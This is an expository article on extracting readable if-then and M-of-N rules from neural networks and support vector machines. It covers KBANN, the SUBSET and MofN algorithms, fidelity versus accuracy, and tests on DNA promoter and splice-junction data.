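# Extracting Readable Rules from Neural Networks and Support Vector Machines

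## Trained classifiers, decision surfaces and extracted rules

Rule extraction is a family of machine-learning methods that restate what a trained classifier does in a form people can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a label, such as "approve" or "decline". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match those of a collection of past cases, and the resulting numbers seldom mean much to a reader. Research on rule extraction started with neural networks. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 for getting rules out of a simple network. Later researchers extended the idea to support vector machines, which are also hard-to-read classifiers.

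### The decision surface and the weights

Suppose a bank's classifier uses only two features of each applicant, yearly income and existing debt. Every possible applicant is then a point on a graph, with debt on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis. The classifier labels each point "approve" or "decline", and the decision surface is the border between the two regions. With two features, this border is a line or a curve, and the same definition holds with two hundred features, although nobody can draw the surface.

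A neural network computes its answer with units, small elements that each add up weighted inputs and respond to the total. The response of one unit is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n - \theta)}}$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are their weights, and $\theta$ is the unit's threshold. The fraction is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The response is 0.5 when the weighted sum equals the threshold, close to 1 when the sum is well above it, and close to 0 when the sum is well below it.

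A bank might use a network with a single unit to decide on loans. The unit has a weight of 0.2 on income and −0.4 on debt, both in thousands of dollars, and a threshold of 4. The bank approves anyone for whom the response exceeds 0.5. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 produces a total of 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88, so the bank approves the loan. If the debt rises to 20, the total falls to −2 and the response to 0.12, so the bank rejects it. The decision surface lies where 0.2 × income − 0.4 × debt = 4, or income = 20 + 2 × debt. With only one unit, the weights are easy to read as a rule that the bank lends to people who earn more than $20,000 plus twice what they owe.

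That stops working once the network has hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the answer. For example, the unit above could be one hidden unit, and a second could become active when income exceeds 30 (weight 0.4 on income, 0 on debt, threshold 12). Both feed into an output unit with a weight of 6 on each. If the output unit's threshold is 9, both hidden units have to be active, so an applicant must pass both tests. The surface then runs roughly level at an income of 30 and bends upward once debt passes 5. If the threshold is 3, either hidden unit is enough, and someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 100 gets the loan. Changing only the output threshold turns an "and" into an "or", even though the output unit has no direct connection to income or debt.

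Different weights can also produce the same surface. In the version that requires both tests, the signs in the first hidden unit can be reversed, giving a weight of −0.2 on income, 0.4 on debt and a threshold of −4. If the unit's weight into the output unit also changes from 6 to −6, and the output threshold from 9 to 3, every applicant gets the same answer as before. Yet income now has a negative weight in the first hidden unit, as though earning more counted against the applicant. A weight can't be interpreted by itself because its effect depends on every weight and threshold between it and the answer. This toy network has only six weights. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a network trained to recognise a type of DNA sequence that had about 3,000 links, each with its own weight.

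### Rules, M-of-N rules and trees

The plainest form of extracted description is the if-then rule: "if income is over 30 and debt is at most 5, approve". Each condition in the "if" part is an antecedent. Because antecedents like these test one feature at a time, such a rule marks out a rectangular region of the sheet, and a slanted border has to become a staircase. For the one-unit network, three steps of the staircase might be:

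- if debt is at most 5 and income is over 30, approve;
- if debt is at most 10 and income is over 40, approve;
- if debt is at most 15 and income is over 50, approve.

An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 is above the network's decision boundary, which is at an income of 32 for that debt, but none of the three rules applies. Narrower steps would close this gap but require more rules. Towell and Shavlik accepted such differences between rules and network as unavoidable in any reasonably complex network. They wrote that there is no limit to the kinds of differences that can arise unless the rules copy a unit and its links exactly, and that the difficulty is to keep errors few without rewriting the whole network as rules.

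An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N antecedents are true, which makes it more compact than ordinary rules. For example, "approve if at least 3 of these 5 hold: steady job, owns a home, no missed payments, income over 30, debt under 10" would take ten ordinary rules, one for each way of choosing three conditions out of five. Towell and Shavlik point out that the form loses no generality, since setting M equal to N gives a plain "and" and setting M to 1 gives a plain "or". The form also suits neural network units, because a unit with several roughly equal weights in effect counts how many of its inputs are on.

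A decision tree arranges the conditions as a sequence of tests. The first might check whether debt is over 10, and the result determines which test of income comes next, and so on down to a label. Each path from the top to a label is an if-then rule, so a tree converts directly into a rule list. Most trees test one feature at a time, so they also approximate a slanted line with a staircase. Duch's lecture notes, *Understanding the data*, describe "oblique" trees, which test weighted combinations of features. An oblique tree could reproduce the bank's slanted line with one test. The notes add that combinations of inputs make the rules harder to understand, and in this example the test would repeat the unit's own formula.

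### Opening the model or questioning it

Extraction methods are usually grouped by how much of the model's interior they use. This scheme comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), and *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) later restated it.

Weight-based extraction, called "decompositional" in the literature, derives rules from a network's individual units. For each hidden and output unit, it searches for combinations of inputs that push the weighted sum past the threshold, and writes each combination as a rule about that unit. It then joins these rules into a description of the whole network. A unit with 20 inputs has about a million subsets of inputs to consider, and each additional input doubles the number, so practical versions limit the search.

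Query-based ("pedagogical") extraction feeds cases to the network, records the outputs, and fits rules or a tree to the resulting pairs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree in this way. Because query-based methods don't use the network's weights, they can in principle work on any classifier, but their evidence covers only the inputs tried.

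Methods that mix the two approaches are called "eclectic". Zhou's example is DEDEC, a method from the mid-1990s. As Duch describes it, DEDEC uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, selects groups of cases based on the most important inputs, and runs an ordinary rule-learning program on those groups.

Diederich reports a 1996 proof by Golea that finding the shortest set of ordinary if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case, which limits what any of these methods can guarantee. According to Zhou, learning rules directly from data is in many cases just as intractable, so the difficulty does not come mainly from using a network.

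### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Two percentages describe how good a set of extracted rules is, and they are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules give the same answer as the model, right or wrong. Zhou writes them side by side. Let $h(x)$ be the correct label for a case $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's label and $f_R(x)$ the rules' label, with $x$ drawn from a set of test cases:

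$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

A rule set's agreement with a network can differ widely from its accuracy. In an invented example, a network classifies 100 past loan applicants by whether they repaid, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Two rule sets approximate the network. Because there are only two labels, either rule set is right whenever it disagrees with the network on one of the network's mistakes.

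| | Agrees where the network is right (80 cases) | Agrees where the network is wrong (20 cases) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set A | 77 | 18 | 95% | 79% |
| Rule set B | 78 | 8 | 86% | 90% |

Rule set A matches the network more closely, largely because it reproduces 18 of the network's mistakes, while rule set B makes more accurate loan decisions. Zhou argues that researchers had conflated two aims, obtaining a readable classifier and understanding a particular network. B is the better choice for the first aim, since the network is then only a means of producing accurate rules and fidelity to it doesn't matter. Understanding the network requires fidelity rather than accuracy, which favors A; rules that outperform the network are then a defect, because they do not describe how it works. Zhou had faced this choice in practice with an extraction algorithm that Zhou and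 colleagues published in 2003, which gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy in one configuration and high accuracy with moderate fidelity in another.

Recent work on surrogates, simpler models built to imitate more complicated ones, supports the distinction. *AtomEx* (2026) builds small scorecards that imitate image-recognition networks and match their decisions about 99% of the time. In two small sets of images that the networks had wrongly assigned to a class (21 and 7 images), the scorecards repeated the mistake in 98% and 91% of cases. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict quantities rather than classes. Some surrogates followed their network closely but predicted worse than a simple linear model fitted directly to the data, so a surrogate can evidently reproduce most of a network's behaviour and still miss the part that made the network worth training.

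A rule set can also have high fidelity but reveal little about the classifier. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags 4 applications out of 100. The rule "never flag anything" agrees with it on the other 96, so its fidelity is 96%, but it gives no information about where the decision surface lies. A rule set with 97% fidelity disagrees with the detector on only one fewer application per 100 than this constant rule does. One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, a practice that *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, records for data with a rare class. The constant rule then scores 100% on the applications the detector passed and 0% on those it flagged.

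Diederich trained a support vector machine to detect an emotional tone in business news, then trained a decision tree on the machine's outputs for 120 articles, of which only 8 were positive. In cross-validation, which tests the tree on articles held back from training, it misclassified 13.3% of articles and missed nearly all the positive ones. Labelling every article negative would have been wrong on only 8 of the 120, or 6.7%.

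A fidelity figure therefore needs a baseline for comparison and a statement of which inputs it covers. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures disagreement as the average squared gap between the surrogate's and the model's predicted probabilities over a specified distribution of inputs. It does not call the result a measure of skill, since the calculation involves no reference predictor. The choice of inputs can greatly affect the figure. The 99% in *AtomEx* mostly reflects the easy task of distinguishing a class from unrelated images. When the other images are look-alikes, the scorecards accept many that the network rejects.

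Even if a surrogate gives all the same answers as the original model, it may use different features to reach them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions, which describe how much each part of the input contributed.

Comprehensibility is the least precise of the three measures. It is usually measured by counting the rules and the antecedents per rule, on the assumption that fewer is better. Towell and Shavlik used such counts, but they called understandability ill-defined and also read individual rules to see whether they meant anything. Counts can mislead. In text classification, as Diederich observes, the antecedents are often frequencies of single words taken out of context, and a short rule made of unrelated words explains little. The 1995 survey also includes consistency,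 which is the extent to which rules extracted after different training runs label new cases in the same way.

### Why people wanted readable models

Towell and Shavlik gave two reasons in 1993 for extracting rules from trained networks. First, it is hard to be confident that a network will be reliable on real problems if people can't understand its decisions. Second, what a network has learned is difficult to transfer to another network and almost impossible to transfer directly to a different kind of system. They compared a trained network to Fermat, who announced a wonderful discovery but left no proof. In their own project, they built roughly correct textbook rules into a network, used training to correct them, and then needed to extract the corrected rules in a form that a biologist could use.

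Diederich lists other motives that the 1995 survey added. Operators of safety-critical systems such as air traffic control or power plants need to see where a model may go wrong, and a person reading its rules may spot regions that the training data covered too thinly. Scientists may find an unsuspected relationship in the rules. Engineers can compare the rules with a specification, but Diederich considers this about halfway to verifying the software, because it proves nothing about the model itself. In an early application to lending, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2001) turned networks' credit decisions into rules and presented them as decision tables, so that experts could explain why an applicant had been turned down.

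In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a rejected mortgage applicant who sues a bank, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses address information and so penalises people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

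The ten test applications are queries in the sense used above. They show that the algorithm discriminates, but not which feature is responsible. To identify that feature, the auditor needs a faithful description of the decision surface. Rule set B in the table is the more accurate of the two, but it could be the wrong one to bring to court because the classifier's mistakes that it corrects may be the decisions at issue. Readability alone is not enough either, since the reader of a tree that mentions addresses must still know what an address can be a proxy for.

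*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in August 2013, summarises the common view of transparency among people in the field. On this view, testing a closed system gives some confidence in it, and a system that people can inspect allows further kinds of checking, but many of the most useful methods are among the least open to inspection. The summary mentions rule extraction as one way to narrow this gap, but describes the techniques as "still fairly primitive" and not yet widely applicable.

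MIRI suggests that a logical system with 200 rules may well be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the advantage is much less clear and may even reverse, since a user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement. MIRI also wonders how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. Scale is the more awkward issue for extracted rules, because a list long enough to follow a large network closely may be no easier to read than the network's weights.

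## Turning a neural network's weights into rules

Extracting rules from weights is easiest when each hidden unit already stands for something a person can name. Towell and Shavlik arranged this by building the network from rules. A program called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) converts a set of roughly correct rules into a network, and ordinary training on labelled examples then adjusts the weights. An extraction algorithm turns the adjusted weights back into rules, which an expert can compare with the originals.

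A program that edits rules directly has to add or delete whole antecedents, while training a network built from the rules can make an antecedent slightly more or less important. Towell and Shavlik suggest that these small steps may allow a closer fit to the correct rules. The trained network no longer looks like the rules that went into it, though, so new rules have to be extracted from it.

### From rules to units and links

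KBANN accepts if-then rules that contain no variables and don't depend on one another in a circle. Most rule sets also contain intermediate conclusions between the inputs and the final answer, and these become the network's hidden units. A rule set without them would produce a network with no hidden units.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the conversion with four rules about lettered conditions. Rules of the same shape for the bank might be:

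- approve if the applicant is creditworthy and the loan is affordable;
- the applicant is creditworthy if there is no past default;
- the applicant is also creditworthy if there is a guarantor and no current arrears;
- the loan is affordable if the applicant has a steady job and low debt.

Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each antecedent becomes a heavy link into that unit. The settings come from Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, who found by experiment that a weight of 4 works well. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. If a rule has P conditions that must be true, the threshold is (P − ½) × 4. For a unit that represents "or", the threshold is always half a weight, or 2. The bank's rules then produce five units:

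| Unit | Heavy links | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No-default route | past default −4 | −2 |
| Guarantor route | guarantor 4, arrears −4 | 2 |
| Affordable | steady job 4, low debt 4 | 6 |
| Creditworthy | no-default route 4, guarantor route 4 | 2 |
| Approve | creditworthy 4, affordable 4 | 6 |

In the "affordable" unit, a steady job and low debt each contribute 4. Together they total 8, which is 2 above the threshold of 6, so the response is 0.88. Either condition alone is 2 below the threshold, and the response is 0.12.

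The two "route" units are needed because a single unit can't combine separate "and" rules. Suppose a conclusion follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven links led straight into one unit, no choice of weights and threshold would work. Conditions 1, 4 and 5 satisfy neither rule, and neither do conditions 2, 3, 6 and 7. But these two wrong combinations use the same seven links as the two rules, so the weights in each pair have the same sum. If both rules exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong combinations must too. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own unit and joins them with an "or".

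At this point the network only reproduces the rules. KBANN next adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant but the rules leave out, such as whether the applicant owns a home. It then assigns each unit a level, equal to the length of its longest path back to an input, and adds the missing links between each level and the next with a weight of zero. Users can also request extra hidden units. Finally, KBANN adds a random number to each weight and threshold, too small to affect the answers but enough to prevent the training problems that symmetrical weights cause. With home ownership included, the bank's network has nine heavy links and fourteen light ones.

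The light links allow training to repair the rules. Suppose past loans show that owning a home is as good a sign of affordability as a steady job or low debt. Training might then raise the weight from "owns a home" to the "affordable" unit from nearly 0 to 4. The threshold is still 6, so any two of the three conditions now make the unit active, and the original "and" rule has become a 2-of-3 rule.

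### Training without losing the rules

Towell and Shavlik trained these networks with backpropagation, the standard method, which works backwards from the output error and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. This is harder than usual in a network built from rules, because its outputs start near 0 or 1 even when they are wrong. With the usual squared-error measure, the correction contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is the output. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.99, so training barely corrects wrong outputs near 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, an error measure that cancels the factor, and report that it improved both training time and accuracy on new examples.

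They also tried a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values. This mainly made the trained network easier to interpret, but they left it out of the experiments in the 1994 paper. For the extraction experiments, they used a gentle "decay" that shrinks every weight slightly after each example, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep reinforcing it.

### The two assumptions behind extraction

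Extraction assumes that every hidden and output unit in the trained network is nearly on (close to 1) or nearly off (close to 0). Each link then carries either its full weight or nothing, so finding a unit's rules means finding which sets of weights add up to more than its threshold. Extraction also assumes that training has not changed what the units stand for, so the rule for the "affordable" unit can keep that name.

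Even before training, the on-or-off assumption holds only roughly in the bank's network. For an applicant with a past default, a guarantor, no arrears, a steady job and low debt, the "creditworthy" and "affordable" units both respond with 0.88. The "approve" unit therefore receives 4 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.88 − 6 = 1.04 and responds with only 0.74. Towell and Shavlik don't regard this as a serious restriction, because a steeper logistic function makes units behave more like on-off switches. If the function multiplies the total by 5, a total of 2 produces a response above 0.9999.

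When units have intermediate values, the extracted rules can predict that a unit is on when it is off, or off when it is on. For example, an output unit might have a threshold of 5 and a weight of 6 from each of two hidden units. If hidden units are either on or off, one being on is enough to turn on the output, so the rule is an "or". But a hidden unit at 0.8 contributes only 4.8, so the output stays off even though 0.8 rounds to "on". Two hidden units at 0.45 contribute 5.4 together, which turns the output on even though each rounds to "off".

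Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) ran into this problem in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* when they added hidden units that corresponded to no rule. The units that came from rules almost always ended up nearly on or nearly off. The added units, which started with weights and thresholds close to zero, were less likely to end up that way. To force them to, the researchers sometimes had to make the logistic function progressively steeper during training. The added units also had no names, so the researchers labelled each one with the position of the stretch of DNA sequence it covered.

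Rules from the added units were also full of double negatives, because the signs of the weights into and out of such a unit are arbitrary, as in the earlier loan network. Towell and colleagues flipped any added unit with a negative threshold before extracting its rule.

A failure of the assumption about meaning is harder to notice. Suppose that during training the "affordable" unit comes to respond mainly to home ownership. The extracted rule for that unit would list the right conditions, but the rule above it would still read "approve if creditworthy and affordable", which would mislead anyone who read only that rule. Towell and Shavlik concluded from their own trained networks that meanings are usually quite stable, but noted that earlier work by Sutton suggests this may not be true in general. They expected large shifts mostly where the original rules lacked a concept that the task required,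 because training then changes existing units to represent it. At a minimum, they proposed flagging shifted rules for review. Adding hidden units would supply the missing concept, but would bring back the problem of unnamed units.

Thrun makes a more general objection in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. In most networks, a concept is spread over several hidden units with intermediate values, so translating the network one unit at a time gives rules about units that have no clear meaning by themselves. Thrun also argues against requiring people who want rules to build their networks to suit this method, because that would exclude most existing networks and discourage the distributed representations that many researchers credit for networks' success on new cases.

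Thrun's alternative checks rules against the network as a whole by working out which outputs are possible when the inputs stay within given ranges. In a test on a robot-arm network with five hidden units, about 11 rules covered half of all arm positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the regions near the decision surface needed increasingly specific rules. So giving up the two assumptions does not guarantee a short description. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact.

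### Subset search

If the two assumptions hold, an obvious way to get rules out of a unit is to search for every set of links that guarantees the threshold is exceeded, whatever the other links carry. Saito and Nakano published a method of this kind in 1988. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) followed with an algorithm called KT, which also finds disconfirming rules, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

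The simplest version tests single links first, then pairs, triples, and so on. Because a unit's activity is never negative, a positive weight can only help activate the next unit, and a negative weight can only hinder it. A link with a positive weight can therefore appear in a rule only as "B is true", and one with a negative weight only as "E is false", which removes many combinations from the search.

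Towell and Shavlik give the example of a small unit with equal weights on B, C and D and the negative of that weight on E. If the weights are 4, 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold is 6, B and C together total 8, which is enough unless E is active and lowers the total to 4. This gives the rule "B and C and not E", and the pairs B and D, and C and D, give similar rules. B, C and D together total 12, or 8 with E active, so the rule "B and C and D" needs no condition on E. The search also finds "B and C and D and not E" but discards it because a shorter rule already covers every such case, which leaves four rules.

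The amount of computation depends on the number of subsets of links, which is 2ⁿ for a unit with n incoming links. Towell and Shavlik's network for one DNA problem has 228 input units. A hidden unit with a link from each of them has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets, far too many for any computer to list.

A faster search would only partly solve the problem, because the list of rules can itself be enormous. If a unit has 20 equal links and needs any 10 of them, each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 is a separate rule that no shorter rule can replace.

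All practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule, which for 20 links reduces the number of sets from about a million to 6,195. Even so, Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for a single output unit in a network with 23 outputs. A fixed limit also fails when the correct rules are long. For one of the DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that the smallest safe limit could still require examining more than 100,000 sets.

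Their own version, SUBSET, limits the number of rules instead. For each unit, it looks for a fixed number of sets of positive links that exceed the threshold. For each set, it then finds sets of negative links strong enough to bring the total back below the threshold, and writes a rule requiring that none of those negative sets is fully active. With the limits they chose, SUBSET produced about 300 rules for each DNA problem. They built it as a "straw man" to compare with their new algorithm, although they considered subset methods the published state of the art at the time. The comparison is therefore with their own implementation, not with Saito and Nakano's or Fu's program.

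### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often concealed a simple pattern. The four rules in the small example above all amount to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Their new algorithm, MofN, looks for this pattern directly. It treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so that it only has to ask how many members of a group are active and never which ones. It has six steps:

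1. Cluster the links into each hidden and output unit. Every link starts in its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Eliminate groups that make no difference to whether the unit is active.
4. Re-optimise the thresholds by retraining them while the weights stay fixed.
5. Extract one rule per unit, which applies when the weighted count of true antecedents exceeds the threshold.
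6. Simplify the rules by removing the weights and thresholds where possible.

Clustering works on these networks because KBANN gives all the heavy links the same initial weight and all the light links a weight near zero. Training then spreads the weights into loose clusters, which the algorithm tightens. A network that starts from random weights lacks this structure, and Towell and Shavlik state that it violates the method's assumptions. They hoped that Nowlan and Hinton's training technique, which draws weights into clusters, would extend the method to other networks.

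The elimination step uses two checks. The first is arithmetic. The algorithm computes the most a group could contribute, compares it with the totals the other groups can reach, and drops the group if it could never move the unit across its threshold. The second is a heuristic. The algorithm runs each training example through the network, sets the groups to zero one at a time, and drops any group whose removal never switches the unit on or off.

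This heuristic makes the rules depend on the training examples as well as on the weights. A group that made no difference for any past applicant may still matter for an unusual future one, and the extracted rule would then give a different decision from the network. Although MofN counts as weight-based extraction, the reliability of its rules depends on the range of cases used in this step.

The thresholds need retraining because averaging and eliminating can change when a unit becomes active, and the altered network may make many more mistakes than the original. In this step, Towell and Shavlik also make the logistic function at least five times steeper, so the units behave more like on-or-off conditions in a rule.

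### Two worked units

The unit in the first worked example has seven incoming links, lettered A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights are 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0. Clustering merges the weights into these two groups because the weights within each group differ by at most 0.2, while the groups are much too far apart to merge. After averaging and rounding, A, C and F have a weight of 6.1, and B, D, E and G have a weight of 1.1.

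To see whether the light group matters, start with the most it can contribute, which is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. With one heavy link active, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which falls short of 10.9. With two heavy links active, the total is already 2 × 6.1 = 12.2 without any help. The light links never change the outcome, so the algorithm eliminates them. The threshold needs no adjustment, and the unit reduces to

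$$\text{active if } 6.1 \times (\text{number true among A, C, F}) > 10.9$$

One true condition gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the final rule is "2 of {A, C, F}". In this case, the rule matches the original unit exactly for inputs that are fully on or off, because before averaging, the highest total with only one heavy link was 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6 and the lowest with two was 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0.

Any threshold from 10.5 up to, but not including, 12.2 gives the same rule. Below 10.5, one heavy link with all four light ones would be enough. At 12.2 or above, two heavy links would need support from the light group or from the third heavy link. Outside this range, dropping the light group would therefore introduce errors. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between extracted rules and networks to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules leave out.

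In the second worked unit, both groups matter. Clustering and averaging have left four conditions (B, C, D and E) with a weight of 5.1 and three (X, Y and Z) with a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10.0. The extracted rule is

$$\text{A if } 5.1 \times (\text{number true among B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 \times (\text{number true among X, Y, Z}) > 10.0$$

Simplifying it means listing the possible totals:

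| True among B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| One | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| Two | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

With two of the heavier conditions, the total is 10.2, so the unit is active whatever X, Y and Z are. With one of them, the unit also needs two of the lighter conditions, since 8.6 is too low and 12.1 is enough. With none, it needs all three lighter conditions, which total 10.5. The algorithm therefore replaces the weighted rule with three others:

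- A if 2 of {B, C, D, E};
- A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z};
- A if X and Y and Z.

Without the M-of-N form, the same unit would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 ordinary rules. Two of the margins are narrow, so a small error in the threshold can change the rules. If the threshold were 10.3 instead of 10.0, for example, two heavier conditions would no longer be enough, and the first rule would also need one of X, Y or Z. The retraining in step 4 therefore affects the rules as well as the final accuracy.

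Removing the weights doesn't always make a rule simpler, so MofN keeps them if removing them would turn one rule into more than five. The earlier version of the algorithm, in Towell and Shavlik's shorter paper, removed weights less readily, keeping them when several different combinations of groups could exceed the threshold.

### Cost and readability

For a network with u units, an average of l links into each unit and n training examples, Towell and Shavlik say that clustering takes time proportional to u × l² and elimination takes time proportional to n × u × l. The remaining steps take time proportional to u × l, except for retraining the thresholds, whose running time has no exact formula. Retraining uses backpropagation, and they cite Hinton's estimate that the running time of backpropagation usually grows with the cube of the number of links. But by this stage the network typically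 has less than a tenth of its original links, and only the thresholds can change.

They describe MofN's overall complexity as roughly cubic in the number of links per unit, and SUBSET's as exponential. If the number of links per unit doubles from 20 to 40, MofN's computation grows about 8-fold, while the number of subsets grows about a million-fold. This comparison applies to the full subset search. Every version that people actually ran limited the number of rules or antecedents, which made the search faster but incomplete.

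The two methods also differ in how readable their rules are. Towell and Shavlik concede that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule, because it is a plain list of conditions. But SUBSET's complete output is usually harder to understand, because it is much longer and more repetitive.

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer reproduce a rule that MofN extracted for a DNA problem. The rule compares a sum of seven weighted counts with a threshold, and they question whether such a rule is fully symbolic. Their objection has some force, because a reader still has to do the same kind of addition as for the original unit, although with far fewer numbers.

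Their own method looks for the pure M-of-N rule that is closest to a unit's weights. In principle, the number of candidates is very large. For a unit with k inputs, each possible rule uses some number N of them, requires each to be either true or false, and sets M anywhere from 1 to N, which gives

$$\sum_{N=1}^{k} N \, 2^{N} \binom{k}{N} = 2k \, 3^{k-1}$$

possible rules. That is 393,660 for 10 inputs and over 46 billion for 20. But if the inputs take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, at most one candidate per choice of M and N can be the closest match, namely the one that uses the N heaviest links with their existing signs. Half or so of those drop out because their threshold would have the wrong sign, and only 30 candidates remain for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

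For each remaining candidate, the method finds the single weight that best fits the unit when all N links share it. It then selects the candidate whose weights are closest to the unit's actual weights. A large distance means that no simple rule fits the unit well. Alexander and Mozer expected MofN to be more accurate than their method, but to need much more computation and to rely on the training examples. They concluded that both methods are useful, depending on whether a person wants a precise description of a unit or the nearest simple one.

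Another way to limit the computation is to remove links before looking for rules. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, prunes the network until, ideally, each hidden unit has only a few inputs, which makes its rules easy to generate. If a hidden unit still has too many inputs, the method trains a small additional network to reproduce that unit's activation values, prunes that network, and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few enough inputs.

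## Testing M-of-N rules on DNA sequences and artificial problems

To test MofN, Towell and Shavlik needed problems with both labelled examples and a set of roughly correct rules. Few real problems had both. They chose two from molecular biology, where each input is a stretch of DNA written with one letter (A, G, T or C) per nucleotide. They also added two artificial problems, where they knew the correct rules and could deliberately introduce errors into them.

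### The DNA problems

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches to begin copying the gene. The promoter data contain 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides each. Of these, 53 are promoters from a published compilation, and each covers the 50 nucleotides before the point where copying starts and the first 7 after it. The other 53 are random pieces of DNA from a virus. RNA polymerase does not bind to this DNA, so it presumably contains no promoters.

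The starting rules, taken from the biology literature, classify a sequence as a promoter if it has the right "contact" and the right "conformation". Contact requires two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their approximate distance from the starting point, and the rules list four alternative letter patterns for each site. Conformation concerns the twist of the DNA helix, which must align the two sites. The rules are far too strict because a sequence must match every letter of a pattern, yet no position has the same nucleotide in every promoter. Three of the most dependable letters in the minus-10 site each have a probability of about 0.85. If they varied independently, 39% of promoters would lack at least one of them. The starting rules rejected all 106 sequences, which gave them 50% accuracy because half the sequences were promoters.

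The other problem concerns splice junctions. When a cell of a higher organism makes a protein, it cuts out unneeded stretches of the genetic sequence (introns) and keeps the rest (exons). The task is to decide whether the middle of a 60-nucleotide sequence is a boundary from exon to intron, from intron to exon, or neither. About half of the 3,190 examples are "neither", and each kind of boundary makes up about a quarter. Towell and Shavlik used a random 1,000 examples to save computing time. Textbook rules classified 61% correctly, again mostly by labeling examples "neither". The rules identified 40% of the intron-to-exon boundaries and 3% of the exon-to-intron boundaries.

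On both problems, Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the examples and testing on each remaining tenth in turn. They compared MofN with four other ways of getting rules:

- C4.5 builds decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules.
- LINUS runs C4.5 with extra inputs that record which of the starting rules' conclusions hold.
- EITHER edits the starting rules directly until they fit every training example.
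- SUBSET is Towell and Shavlik's own version of subset search.

EITHER's results come from its developer's thesis rather than new runs. EITHER can't handle rules that contain "not", so it has no result for splice junctions.

### Accuracy on new sequences

On the promoter data, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those of the four other methods, which had similar accuracy to one another. MofN's rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks they came from. Giving C4.5 the starting rules, as LINUS does, did not help. LINUS was slightly less accurate than C4.5 alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

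*E. coli promoter gene sequences (DNA) with associated imperfect domain theory* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the errors of several methods when each of the 106 sequences in turn served as the only test case. KBANN's networks made 4 errors, ordinary neural networks 8, a biologist's hand-built method 12, and ID3, a decision-tree program, 19. The network errors were measured before any rules were extracted, so they indicate how much accuracy the rules had to preserve.

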